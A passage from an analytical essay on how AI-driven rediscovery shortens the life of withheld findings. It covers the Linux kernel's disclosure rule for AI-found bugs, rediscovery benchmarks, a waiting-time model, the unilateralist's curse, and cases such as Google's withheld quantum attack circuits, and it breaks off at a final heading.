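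Tarreau, who was already revising the guidance, thought this was "only 99.9% true". Tarreau (2026) explained in *Documentation* that results depend on how a person works with the tool, and even more on luck, so a persistent user might occasionally find something that nobody else would. But the list had recently received up to three reports of the same issue within two days, and most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. Tarreau wanted to allow rare exceptions but could not think how to word one. Any exemption for people who consider their own work unusual would have applied to nearly everyone.

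Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed with Torvalds because of the duplicates. He added that AI companies feed their models' output back into later versions or at least monitor it, so a flaw found with a chatbot is no longer known only to the finder. Joshua Peisach objected that a bug anyone could find is different from a bug people know about. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, compared an unreported bug to a needle in a haystack, which somebody still has to look for, and warned that immediate disclosure would bring it to many more people's attention. Peisach gave the example of a recent flaw that got its own website before it had a fix.

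Peisach's objection is a good one, and critics of the toxin commentary had raised the same worry about attention. The maintainers partly addressed it by separating the existence of a bug from the means of using it. Peter Zijlstra suggested that reporters could publish code that crashes the system but not a "full blown exploit", and Torvalds liked how clear that distinction was. The Linux kernel documentation now says that anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". It is stricter than Zijlstra's suggestion in that it tells reporters not to post a reproducer (code that triggers the bug). They should only mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately.

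The kernel's maintainers reached much the same compromise as the toxin researchers, who published the idea but kept the list private. But an AI tool that can find the bug can often write the reproducer too, as the maintainers acknowledge in their guidance. Keeping the reproducer private mainly slows down people who have no such tool or would not bother to use one.

### How strong is the maintainers' evidence?

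The maintainers are well placed to notice duplicates, but they have not published a rate. "Often on the same day" could describe half of all AI-found bugs or a memorable tenth of them. Public information may also have contributed to some duplicates. In the release notes announcing the new rule, quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but theyre making the security* (2026), Torvalds complained that people spend their time telling people who report bugs that a bug "was already fixed a week/month ago". Someone who reports a bug a month after its public repair may have found it independently, but the report is weak evidence of how long the bug would have stayed secret.

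One contributor to oss-security's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), however, had seen "little evidence" of duplicates, having sent about a dozen reports to one major project without hearing that any was a repeat. A dozen reports from one person is weak evidence against what the maintainers see across a whole list, but it suggests that the problem varies between projects, and Linux attracts an unusual number of bug hunters.

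The surge may also be partly temporary. A new kind of tool exposes a backlog of old flaws, and everyone who tries it finds the easiest ones first. Peisach asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program contains only so many bugs. But developers keep writing new code, and for now the backlog looks large. According to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*, the research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

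### Do the same tools find the same bugs?

Experiments help explain the duplicates. Paina and colleagues took 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had ten AI models search the old code. The best run found only 20.8% of the listed bugs, but a panel of AI judges, whose verdicts largely agreed with a human grader's, confirmed that 84% of the models' unlisted findings were also real bugs. The models tended to notice local slips such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed cases where the program mishandled some kind of input.

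The agents' findings resembled one another much more closely. All the models reported a similar mix of bug types, and repeated runs of one model overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes, even within the same type of bug. Some of that similarity may come from the experiment, since every model received the same files, divided the same way, and the same background notes. But people who use the same popular tool in its standard form also search under similar conditions.

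The kernel debate left out how the way a flaw is found affects the case for withholding it. A flaw found with a popular AI tool is likely to turn up again soon, because the next user's search will have the same bias. A flaw that a person found by an unusual route may stay hidden longer, even when many people are running AI searches on the same code. The bugs in this experiment were mostly ordinary, so the pattern may be weaker for serious security flaws.

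*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), from the security company AISLE, tested directly whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 security flaws that the company's own AI system had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Luck mattered, as Tarreau had said, and in 62% of the cases where a model found a flaw, it also missed that flaw in at least one of its four attempts. Running several different models worked better than repeating one, so people using different tools will together find more flaws than any of them could alone.

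Those figures overstate how easily a stranger would repeat the discoveries, because the researchers told each model which files to examine, a large hint in a project with hundreds of files. Paina and colleagues found that ordinary agents recovered less than 1% of the listed bugs when asked to audit a whole project, and about ten times as many when the researchers divided the work into small portions.

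The results were also weaker for some of the most publicised flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a test on six bugs associated with Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 found three of the six over three attempts at each, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Six bugs are too few for a reliable rate, and stronger models have since replaced all three. Still, the test suggests that a finding made with the most advanced model can stay out of reach of public tools for a while, depending on how quickly those tools improve.

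### Unpublished and simultaneous results in science

Scientists have no equivalent of a bug tracker, so nobody can calculate a rediscovery rate for them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which about 100 experts helped to write, says that AI "co-scientists" have become better at rediscovering novel findings. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary on that report, adds that these include findings scientists had not yet published, though its author remains "a skeptic on this front".

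Such tests may not show independent discovery, because a scientist who tries a system on an unpublished result has to ask it a question, and the question reveals that there is an answer worth finding and roughly where it lies. The scientist's earlier papers may also contain much of the reasoning. An outsider could read those papers but would not know which question to ask. The test therefore shows that a machine can complete the last step once someone has pointed to it, much as AISLE's models could find a flaw once they had the right file.

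A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards whether two groups found the same thing independently. Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported that Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Rodríguez Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that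 its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

If Anthropic's account is complete, anyone with enough agents and the same public databases could have found a team's unpublished result in less than a day. If the Copenhagen work somehow influenced the search, the finding was not independent, and scientists can lose control of a secret by discussing it with an AI system. Kroah-Hartman had made that argument about software bugs, although Anthropic's statement contradicts it for Claude. Human guidance would be an intermediate case, because an expert who knows where the field is heading can aim a search well without having seen anyone's private results. Under all three explanations, a team has little assurance that withholding a finding will keep it secret.

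The clearest case of near-simultaneous discovery comes from mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers by almost the same formula. There is a fast method for calculating the determinant, and the proofs establish that no comparably fast method using only addition and multiplication exists for the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both companies supplied versions that a computer can check line by line.

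OpenAI is unlikely to have built its proof from Anthropic's in the few hours available, so it would probably have had a proof even if Anthropic had withheld its own. But the two efforts were not fully independent, since both companies were pursuing a famous problem and their models had presumably learned from the same published mathematics.

The proofs were released on the same day but could have been found weeks apart, because a company that already has a proof has a strong reason to release it when a rival does. Herr and colleagues faced the same problem when they had to use the date a flaw was reported in place of the date it was discovered. Still, a gap of weeks is very short compared with the more than four decades in which nobody found a proof. Similarly, nobody reported the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL for years, and then in 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it independently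 within days of each other. How long a result has stayed hidden is a poor guide to how long it will stay hidden once better tools arrive.

These scientific cases show that rivals with similar resources now tend to make the same finding at about the same time, as the two influenza groups did in 2011. They do not show that the general public can make such findings, because two of the world's leading AI companies found the proofs and few people can run 950 agents.

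### Where the comparison with toxins breaks down

People who search the same program for bugs are examining identical code, so they can all find the same bug. Chemists who use a generative model draw from an enormous range of possible molecules, which makes the general finding that the software can propose toxins much easier to rediscover than any particular molecule. Two teams that repeated the 2022 search would certainly both make that general finding, but their lists of molecules might be quite different. Some overlap is likely, since the original search produced several known weapons, but nobody can infer its extent from the figures on software bugs.

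A bigger difference is that a bug can be tested immediately. A programmer runs the reproducer, and the system either fails or does not. The Linux kernel documentation even states that an issue which nobody can reproduce "is not a security bug". A computer can check a mathematical proof just as decisively. The CRISPR-like system is harder to test. The search that found it took less than a day, but its function was still unknown in early October.

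A predicted toxin is harder still to confirm, because someone has to make and test the substance. Agreement between two programs doesn't confirm the prediction, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same data. Someone who rediscovers a predicted toxin has only the same untested guess, unlike someone who rediscovers a software flaw, who has a working weapon. Routine search can make such guesses common, but it can't reproduce a laboratory result showing which of them are right, so a team that withholds one is still keeping back scarce information.

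## How much time does secrecy buy when many people can search?

Withholding a dangerous finding gains time only until someone else finds it and either publishes or misuses it. A simple model shows how that time depends on how many others are searching, how fast they work and what they do when they succeed. The model's input rates and percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for hazardous biology or chemistry, and measured rediscovery rates differ widely even for software bugs.

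### A month instead of five years

Suppose n groups search independently, and each finds the result at a constant average rate of r times a year. The probability that nobody has found it after t years is then e^(−nrt), and the average wait for the first rediscovery is 1/(nr) years.

In a specialist field, perhaps only ten groups have the necessary skill, and each would need 50 years on average to make the finding. Then r is 0.02, nr is 0.2, and the first rediscovery comes after five years on average. In a crowded field, AI tools might let 100 groups search, each needing a little over eight years on average. Then nr is 12 and the average wait is one month. The finding would still seem difficult to each group, which may help explain why so many people who reported Linux bugs wrongly believed they had done something exceptional.

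Whether a month is enough depends on how long the defence takes. If defenders need two months, the chance that nobody else finds the result first is 0.97 in the specialist field and 0.14 in the crowded one. But if they need ten years, the chance is 0.14 even in the specialist field. This chance depends only on the product nrt, so halving the time a defence takes raises it as much as halving the number of searchers.

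### What the other finders do

A rediscovery does no harm if the finder also keeps quiet. Suppose one of the 100 groups in the crowded field is malicious and the other 99 would stay silent. The malicious group must then find the result itself, which takes a little over eight years on average. If half of all finders publish instead, the result becomes public after about two months.

| What finders do in the crowded field | Average time until misuse or publication | Chance of two clear months |
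|---|---|---|
| 1% misuse the result, the rest stay silent | 8.3 years | 98% |
| 5% misuse or publish it | 20 months | 90% |
| Half publish it | 2 months | 37% |
| All misuse or publish it | 1 month | 14% |

A norm of silence can therefore still delay a malicious group by years when search is routine, but only if nearly everyone follows it. The eight-year figure also assumes that the malicious group searches no faster than the others. If it searched ten times as fast, because it wanted this result and the others were mostly looking for something else, the delay would be ten months.

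The original team cannot tell which row of the table describes its situation. Others who find the result won't announce it if they want to keep it secret or misuse it, so several years without an announcement could mean that nobody else has found it or that a dozen groups have.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even when every finder means well, one of them may mistakenly decide to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each member of a group can act alone and judges independently whether acting would do good. Some will overestimate the benefits and others will underestimate them, so if one person is enough to publish a finding, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, in auctions, the winner tends to be the bidder who overvalued the item most.

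If N groups have the result and each has a probability p of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 10%, the chance is 41% for five groups and 96% for 30. In the crowded field, five groups would have the result after about five months and 30 after about three years. In the specialist field, five of the ten groups would have it after about 35 years.

The paper derives p from errors of judgement. Each agent's estimate is the true value of acting plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

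One of the paper's historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a hugely powerful chain reaction. He rightly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the curse also explained why scientists had synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, since work that ought to be left alone will happen if just one researcher in 100 pursues it.

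Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that well-meaning people in this position should become less likely to act alone. The finders could talk to the others, but they may not know who the others are, and explaining the problem may reveal the hazard. They could also demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, four agents do best if each acts only when the apparent benefit exceeds one standard deviation. Another option is to follow a rule, such as publishing only if they think a majority of those able to publish would agree. Bostrom and his coauthors suggest that the journals' screening of manuscripts after 2003 may have helped in this way.

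Journal screening can reach people who want to publish in journals, but it does much less to stop strangers who find a result with a public tool and post it online. These strangers could still raise their own threshold for publishing or imagine a vote without contacting anyone, but they would first have to realise that other people probably have the same result. Persuading them of that could help a lot. If it cut each group's chance of publishing from 10% to 1%, the chance of publication among 30 groups would fall from 96% to 26%.

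The main objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They admit that their principle might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasizes that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them.

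That answer is speculative, but the objection matters less for hazardous details than for warnings. The formula does not show that publication is harmful. When publication would do good, it helps that only one group has to notice. Ellsberg gave people information about their government that they could act on, whereas a list of suspected poisons gives the public very little to act on. Less is therefore lost if everyone who has such a list is too cautious to publish it.

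### When searches are not independent

The waiting-time formula treats 100 groups as 100 independent chances of discovery. Groups that use the same AI tool are not independent, and switching to another company's tool may not make them so. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so counting providers overstates how different the models are. The models do still differ, since those that Simecek and colleagues tested shared only some blind spots, and r varies from tool to tool.

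Sharing tools can lengthen the wait for the first rediscovery and then make the result spread faster. Suppose the 100 groups share ten tools, with ten groups using each, and all the groups with the same tool succeed together. There are then ten independent searches, so the average wait rises from one month to ten. But ten groups then get the result at once. If each has a 10% chance of publishing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

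An average rate of discovery can also mislead when many people use the same tools. If popular tools find half of all hazardous results at a combined rate of 24 times a year and never find the other half, the average is still 12 times a year, but a randomly chosen result now has a 51% chance of staying unfound for two months, compared with 14% before. A result that really has stayed unfound for two months is almost certainly one that the tools miss. This gives its discoverers little assurance, because someone may have found it without announcing it, and the next release of a popular tool may be able to find it.

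Announcing a result also raises the rate, because it tells people there is something to find. If an announcement without details made everyone search ten times as fast, the average wait would fall from five years to six months in the specialist field, and from one month to three days in the crowded one. Because far more time would be lost in the specialist field, a vague public warning needs a stronger justification when few people are looking, and private warnings are more attractive.

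### When is a flaw worth disclosing?

So far the model has counted publication only as a loss, although it can also help defenders. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, weighed the two effects for software. Imagine a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If the researcher tells the developer, a fix and a public notice follow, and attackers then break into computers whose owners have not installed the fix. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher says nothing, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the flaw, which happens with probability p_r. Attackers then use it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public cost follows anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if:

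p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, disclosure is worthwhile only if rediscovery is more than 80% likely. Rescorla thought it was usually much less likely than that. Records of flaws up to 2003 did not clearly show that researchers were using up the supply of flaws, and if the supply is almost endless, two people will seldom find the same one. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show disclosure to be worthwhile.

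Even if someone eventually finds every flaw, delay has some value, because most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. One of Rescorla's fitted curves implies an average wait of about four years. If people discount future losses by 3% a year, a loss after such a wait counts for 89% as much as the same loss today. With the crowded field's average wait of one month, the figure is 99.75%, so delay has almost no benefit. That result depends on Rescorla's deliberately pessimistic assumption that every rediscoverer is an attacker. If only 1% are attackers and the rest stay silent, the figure falls to about 80%, which makes secrecy worthwhile again.

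Rescorla also assumed that researchers find flaws in random order. He acknowledged that if they always found flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw the first researcher kept quiet. Thor Lancelot Simon objected in a 2004 mailing-list exchange that, in his experience, people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. The duplicate reports now coming from AI tools make Simon's objection much stronger.

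Later economists asked how long a secret should last. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a policy that gives the developer a protected period before the public learns of a flaw. The length of that period affects how quickly and how well the developer writes the fix. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the model's best deadline as long enough for the developer to write a fix but short enough to discourage delay. The software industry settled on 90 days. At the illustrative rates, a secret has a 95% chance of lasting 90 days in the specialist field and a 5% chance in the crowded one.

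Easy search therefore favours earlier disclosure, at least for flaws that developers can fix. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, where disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy for the attacker. An attacker who would have found the flaw anyway learns less from the announcement.

### Who gains more from knowing?

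Disclosure works unusually well for software because developers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to millions of machines automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying the lessons of software to fields where defenders have no such remedy. In 2003, for instance, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace every lock in the system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Similarly, a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker, and some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

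Shevlane and Dafoe compare what attackers and defenders would each gain from publication. Attackers' gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Defenders' gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread. A high rediscovery rate is evidence only about whether people would have obtained the knowledge anyway. If there is no practical defence, publication can do net harm even when someone rediscovers the result every month.

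Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". AI search shrinks this zone at the top, because more people can make the discovery themselves. It may also widen the zone at the bottom if AI helps less skilled people use what they read, so publication could end up mattering more or less than before. Releasing code or a finished tool mostly helps the less skilled, while an insight alone is more useful to people who could build the rest.

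People often defend publication by saying that someone else will publish soon anyway. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 because of possible misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same and that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every researcher can point to the others and nobody exercises restraint.

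That is good advice for people who might follow a common norm. It works less well when many of the likely publishers have never heard of the norm and would not change their behaviour whatever the field decided. A researcher has to take these strangers' discoveries as given, just as Shevlane and Dafoe already do with discoveries by attackers. The Linux rule on AI-found bugs passes Shevlane and Dafoe's test better than the Brown students' argument does, because it applies to everyone who reports such a bug and the maintainers chose it with the flood of such reports in mind.

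### What a head start is worth

Defenders usually need more time than attackers. Both have to find the flaw, but an attacker then has to write a program to exploit it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. According to Landolt and colleagues, a period of secrecy makes up for this when attackers do not already know the flaw, developers can fix it before others find it, and attackers need a long time to work backwards from the released fix to the flaw. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold. Working backwards from a fix once took days or weeks and now takes hours.

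Even if keeping a single flaw secret no longer gives defenders enough time, they may still gain time by getting better tools first. In Landolt and colleagues' model, releasing a powerful AI system to everyone at once does not help defenders, because attackers speed up too, but giving it to defenders first does. The sizes of these effects are weaker evidence than the basic argument, because they come from a panel of language models that estimated how capable each side would be. In a practical example of early access, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the AI system's public release.

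Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied a group of large American companies after Anthropic gave them the same model in April 2026. Their disclosures of flaws more than doubled relative to those of Chinese and Russian technology companies without access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70%.

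Those falls came from the increase in disclosures, since the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a company discloses more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share drops by more than half. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, which was a real risk. It does not show that the companies suffered fewer attacks, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes. The main comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic chose which companies got the model and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules.

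The head start also changed where other people searched. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, did not have the model. Those who had previously worked only on the favoured companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. In terms of the waiting-time model, n rose for companies without early access, so someone else probably found a given flaw in their software sooner.

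## What happened when findings were withheld?

Few teams announce that they are withholding a finding, so only a handful of cases show how long such secrets last. In two biology cases from the early 2010s, the people involved eventually decided to release the details. In 2026, Google withheld the design of a quantum attack on encryption, and an outside researcher published an equivalent design two months later. Anthropic and OpenAI are now withholding other weaknesses in encryption.

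| Finding | Part withheld | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered H5N1 influenza (2011) | Methods and genetic changes | 4 to 6 months | Journals published both papers with the details |
| Botulinum toxin (2013) | Genetic sequence | Just over a year | The sequence became public, and an existing antitoxin worked |
| Quantum attack on encryption (March 2026) | The attack's design | 2 months | An outsider published a similar design |
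| Weaknesses in current encryption (December 2026) | Nearly everything | Still secret | Unknown |

These cases all drew public attention, which may have shortened the time the findings stayed secret. A team that says nothing might keep its finding secret for longer, and nobody outside the team would know.

### Two cases from biology

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, in its first request of this kind, the US biosecurity advisory board asked both journals to print the conclusions but leave out the methods and the genetic changes.

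The plan required a private channel for giving scientists and health agencies the missing details, but officials did not find a workable one. In February 2012, experts at a WHO meeting in Geneva said they would rather see the full papers published later than partial ones soon. In March, the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, voting for publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out by the end of June.

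The delay was too short for anyone to develop a new vaccine. It coincided with the US government's first policy for reviewing dual-use research of concern and with an agreement among influenza researchers to pause such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. The public argument probably contributed more to those changes than the secrecy did. It also made two technical papers famous, an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard. As far as anyone knows, no third group reached the result in the meantime, but few laboratories could have done the experiments.

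In October 2013, researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported finding what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it, and planned to publish the sequence once there was a treatment. The sequence became public a little over a year later. In 2015, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin.

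The sequence was easy to keep secret because it came from a bacterium that only one laboratory had, and nobody could have worked it out by searching public data. The researchers also had a clear condition for ending the secrecy. But other laboratories needed the bacterium or its sequence to check whether the danger was real, so withholding the sequence could delay the test that would make secrecy unnecessary.

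### Google publishes the cost of an attack

Elliptic curve cryptography protects much of the internet's traffic and most cryptocurrencies. Breaking it requires a calculation that would take ordinary computers far too long, but that a large enough quantum computer could finish quickly. No such machine exists, but companies and governments want to know how large it would have to be, because replacing encryption takes years and they have to decide when to start.

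Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to carry out the most demanding part of a quantum attack on encryption with far fewer computing resources. In the blog post *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney writes that similar improvements had always been published immediately, but that this one met objections. Gidney put the chance that a code-breaking quantum computer could exist within years at between 10% and 50%. In that case, some companies might not replace their encryption in time, and publishing the details might help attackers more than defenders.

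On March 31, 2026, Google compromised by publishing the computing resources needed for the attack but withholding the circuits, the lists of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could run the attack in a few minutes. The previous estimate was about 20 times as many qubits. Google had consulted the US government, and it urged other research teams to disclose their results in the same way.

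Google's technical paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), defends withholding the circuits by comparing it to coordinated disclosure, which gives developers time to fix a vulnerability. The paper argues that the same principle applies because cryptocurrencies are hard to fix.

Google also did not want people to have to take its figures on trust. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and Babbush and Neven worried that unsupported estimates could themselves amount to an attack on the currency. The company therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that something exists without revealing it.

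Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains zero-knowledge proofs with a sum. Someone can prove they know two numbers that add up to 5 without revealing whether the numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case, the hidden input was a circuit. A program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and operations the circuit used. The proof showed that the program had run properly and that the circuit stayed within the stated limits.

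Such a proof is only as reliable as the program used to produce it. Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits, a security company, exploited bugs in the program to forge a proof for a circuit that seemed to need none of the most resource-intensive operations but actually needed about six million. Google fixed the bugs, and its own estimates still stood. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had released the program with thorough instructions. Outsiders could not run such a useful check on the part Google withheld.

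### An outsider publishes a similar design

On June 1, 62 days after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of Inria, France's national computer science institute, posted a full design with working code. It needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer of the expensive operations, known as Toffoli gates. The next month, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) described another open design, which used far fewer qubits but many more operations. Its comparison of the different designs gives these approximate costs for the whole attack:

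| Design | Logical (error-corrected) qubits | Toffoli gates | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 81 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 64 million | No |
| Inria, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 72 million | Yes |
| Inria, fewest gates | 1,446 | 58 million | Yes |
| July design | 835 | 2 billion | Yes |

Schrottenloher (2026) released everything in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, explaining briefly that earlier papers on the subject had aimed to be fully reproducible and that this one followed their practice. The paper leaves a full discussion of Google's arguments to others. Google had asked the whole field to adopt its approach, but one researcher who preferred the old norm was enough to end the secret, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

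Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and explained that the team had never expected the secret to last the year, mainly because Google had already published the key idea. Quantum circuits for different purposes share many parts, and a few months before the announcement the team had described an improvement to one of those parts in a paper about an unrelated algorithm. An outsider only had to "read over our prior papers and put two and two together".

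Gidney made the discovery before that earlier paper came out, so Google could in principle have withheld both. But then it would also have had to withhold any other work that used the same technique, including work with no connection to codebreaking. Gidney compares secrets to lies, since keeping one secret means keeping another. An editor who reviews one manuscript at a time could easily miss this problem, because the earlier paper would have looked harmless.

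Gidney also criticized the announcement itself. Quantum computing is a tiny field, so announcing a secret solution could easily multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred. Knowing that a solution exists also helps them find it. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and hostile governments also learn from a zero-knowledge proof exactly whom to threaten, which would matter a great deal if a code-breaking machine already existed.

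Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." Ivezic (2026), who runs a consultancy on quantum threats, agreed in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, and called it a contradiction to publish the resources a design needs while hiding the design. Ivezic is right that this combination was unstable in this case, but it would be more stable for a result that outsiders could not deduce from published work, such as the botulinum sequence.

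### Did the announcement speed up the rediscovery?

Google's announcement shaped Schrottenloher's work. Schrottenloher set out to match Google's result, compared the paper's figures with Google's, and took the overall structure from what Google had revealed, so only the withheld part was left to work out. The rediscovery was therefore not fully independent, and it might have come much later if Google had said nothing.

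The timing is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Gidney's improvement stayed private for about ten months before the announcement and only two months after it, but the paper containing the key idea had been public for only about five of those ten months. Suppose someone was bound to make the discovery within seven months of that paper's appearance, and was equally likely to do so at any point. Even if the announcement had no effect, there would be a two-in-seven chance, or 29%, of the discovery happening in the last two months.

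Other people were also already working on the problem. Trail of Bits mentions a preprint by Han Luo and colleagues that reduced the resources needed for one part of the attack. It came out, with its code, within days of Google's announcement, probably too soon to have been a response. Schrottenloher and two colleagues had earlier produced a design that needed slightly fewer qubits than Google's but more than 3,000 times as many Toffoli gates, so he was already well placed to find a better one.

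The best evidence of the announcement's effect is a public contest that Eigen Labs, a cryptocurrency company, launched in late May. Gidney calls the contest a direct consequence of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports that more than 100 participants produced over 400 accepted improvements in the contest's first eight weeks. Far fewer people must have been working on this narrow problem before March.

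The contest started only days before Schrottenloher posted his design, so it is unlikely to have led him to the design. Participants could then study his design as well as one another's. The contest therefore shows how much activity can follow an announcement and an open publication together, but it can't show how much the announcement alone would have caused.

One case is also too few to calculate a reliable rate. If discoveries occur at a constant average rate, as the waiting-time model assumes, a single wait of 62 days gives a 95% confidence interval for the average wait of 17 days to nearly seven years. The case is good evidence that secrecy can fail quickly after an announcement, but it is a weak basis for predicting how long the next secret will last.

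### What part did AI play?

AI had no evident part in the rediscovery that ended Google's secret. The secret failed as scientific secrets ordinarily do, when another able researcher caught up. Gidney attributes the rediscovery to a specialist reading earlier papers, and Schrottenloher traces his main ideas to earlier work by other researchers.

AI had a larger part in the contest. *ECDSA.Fail* describes a program that automatically checked each entry and calculated the resources it required. A public leaderboard let everyone copy the best ideas so far, and participants could edit the circuits themselves or have AI agents do it. The organisers had thus provided most of a search routine, with its goal taken from Google's announcement.

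According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, the contest's founder, Sreeram Kannan, said that two students on the company's team had used AI agents to reach about 80% of Google's hidden result in a weekend. One was an undergraduate and the other was 18. If that is true, people with far less experience than Schrottenloher got most of the way to the result. But Kannan was promoting the contest, and it is unclear what the 80% measures. The students also began with published circuits and knew what they were trying to match.

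*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), a paper that grew out of the contest, is more cautious. It says that "human research remained essential" and that participants adopted an overall structure that Google's researchers had introduced. Participants chose their own tools and budgets, and many kept their failed attempts private, so the records cannot show whether the AI agents did better than people working without them. The records do suggest that once experts have found a promising approach, a crowd with AI tools can refine it quickly.

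### Who gained from two months of secrecy?

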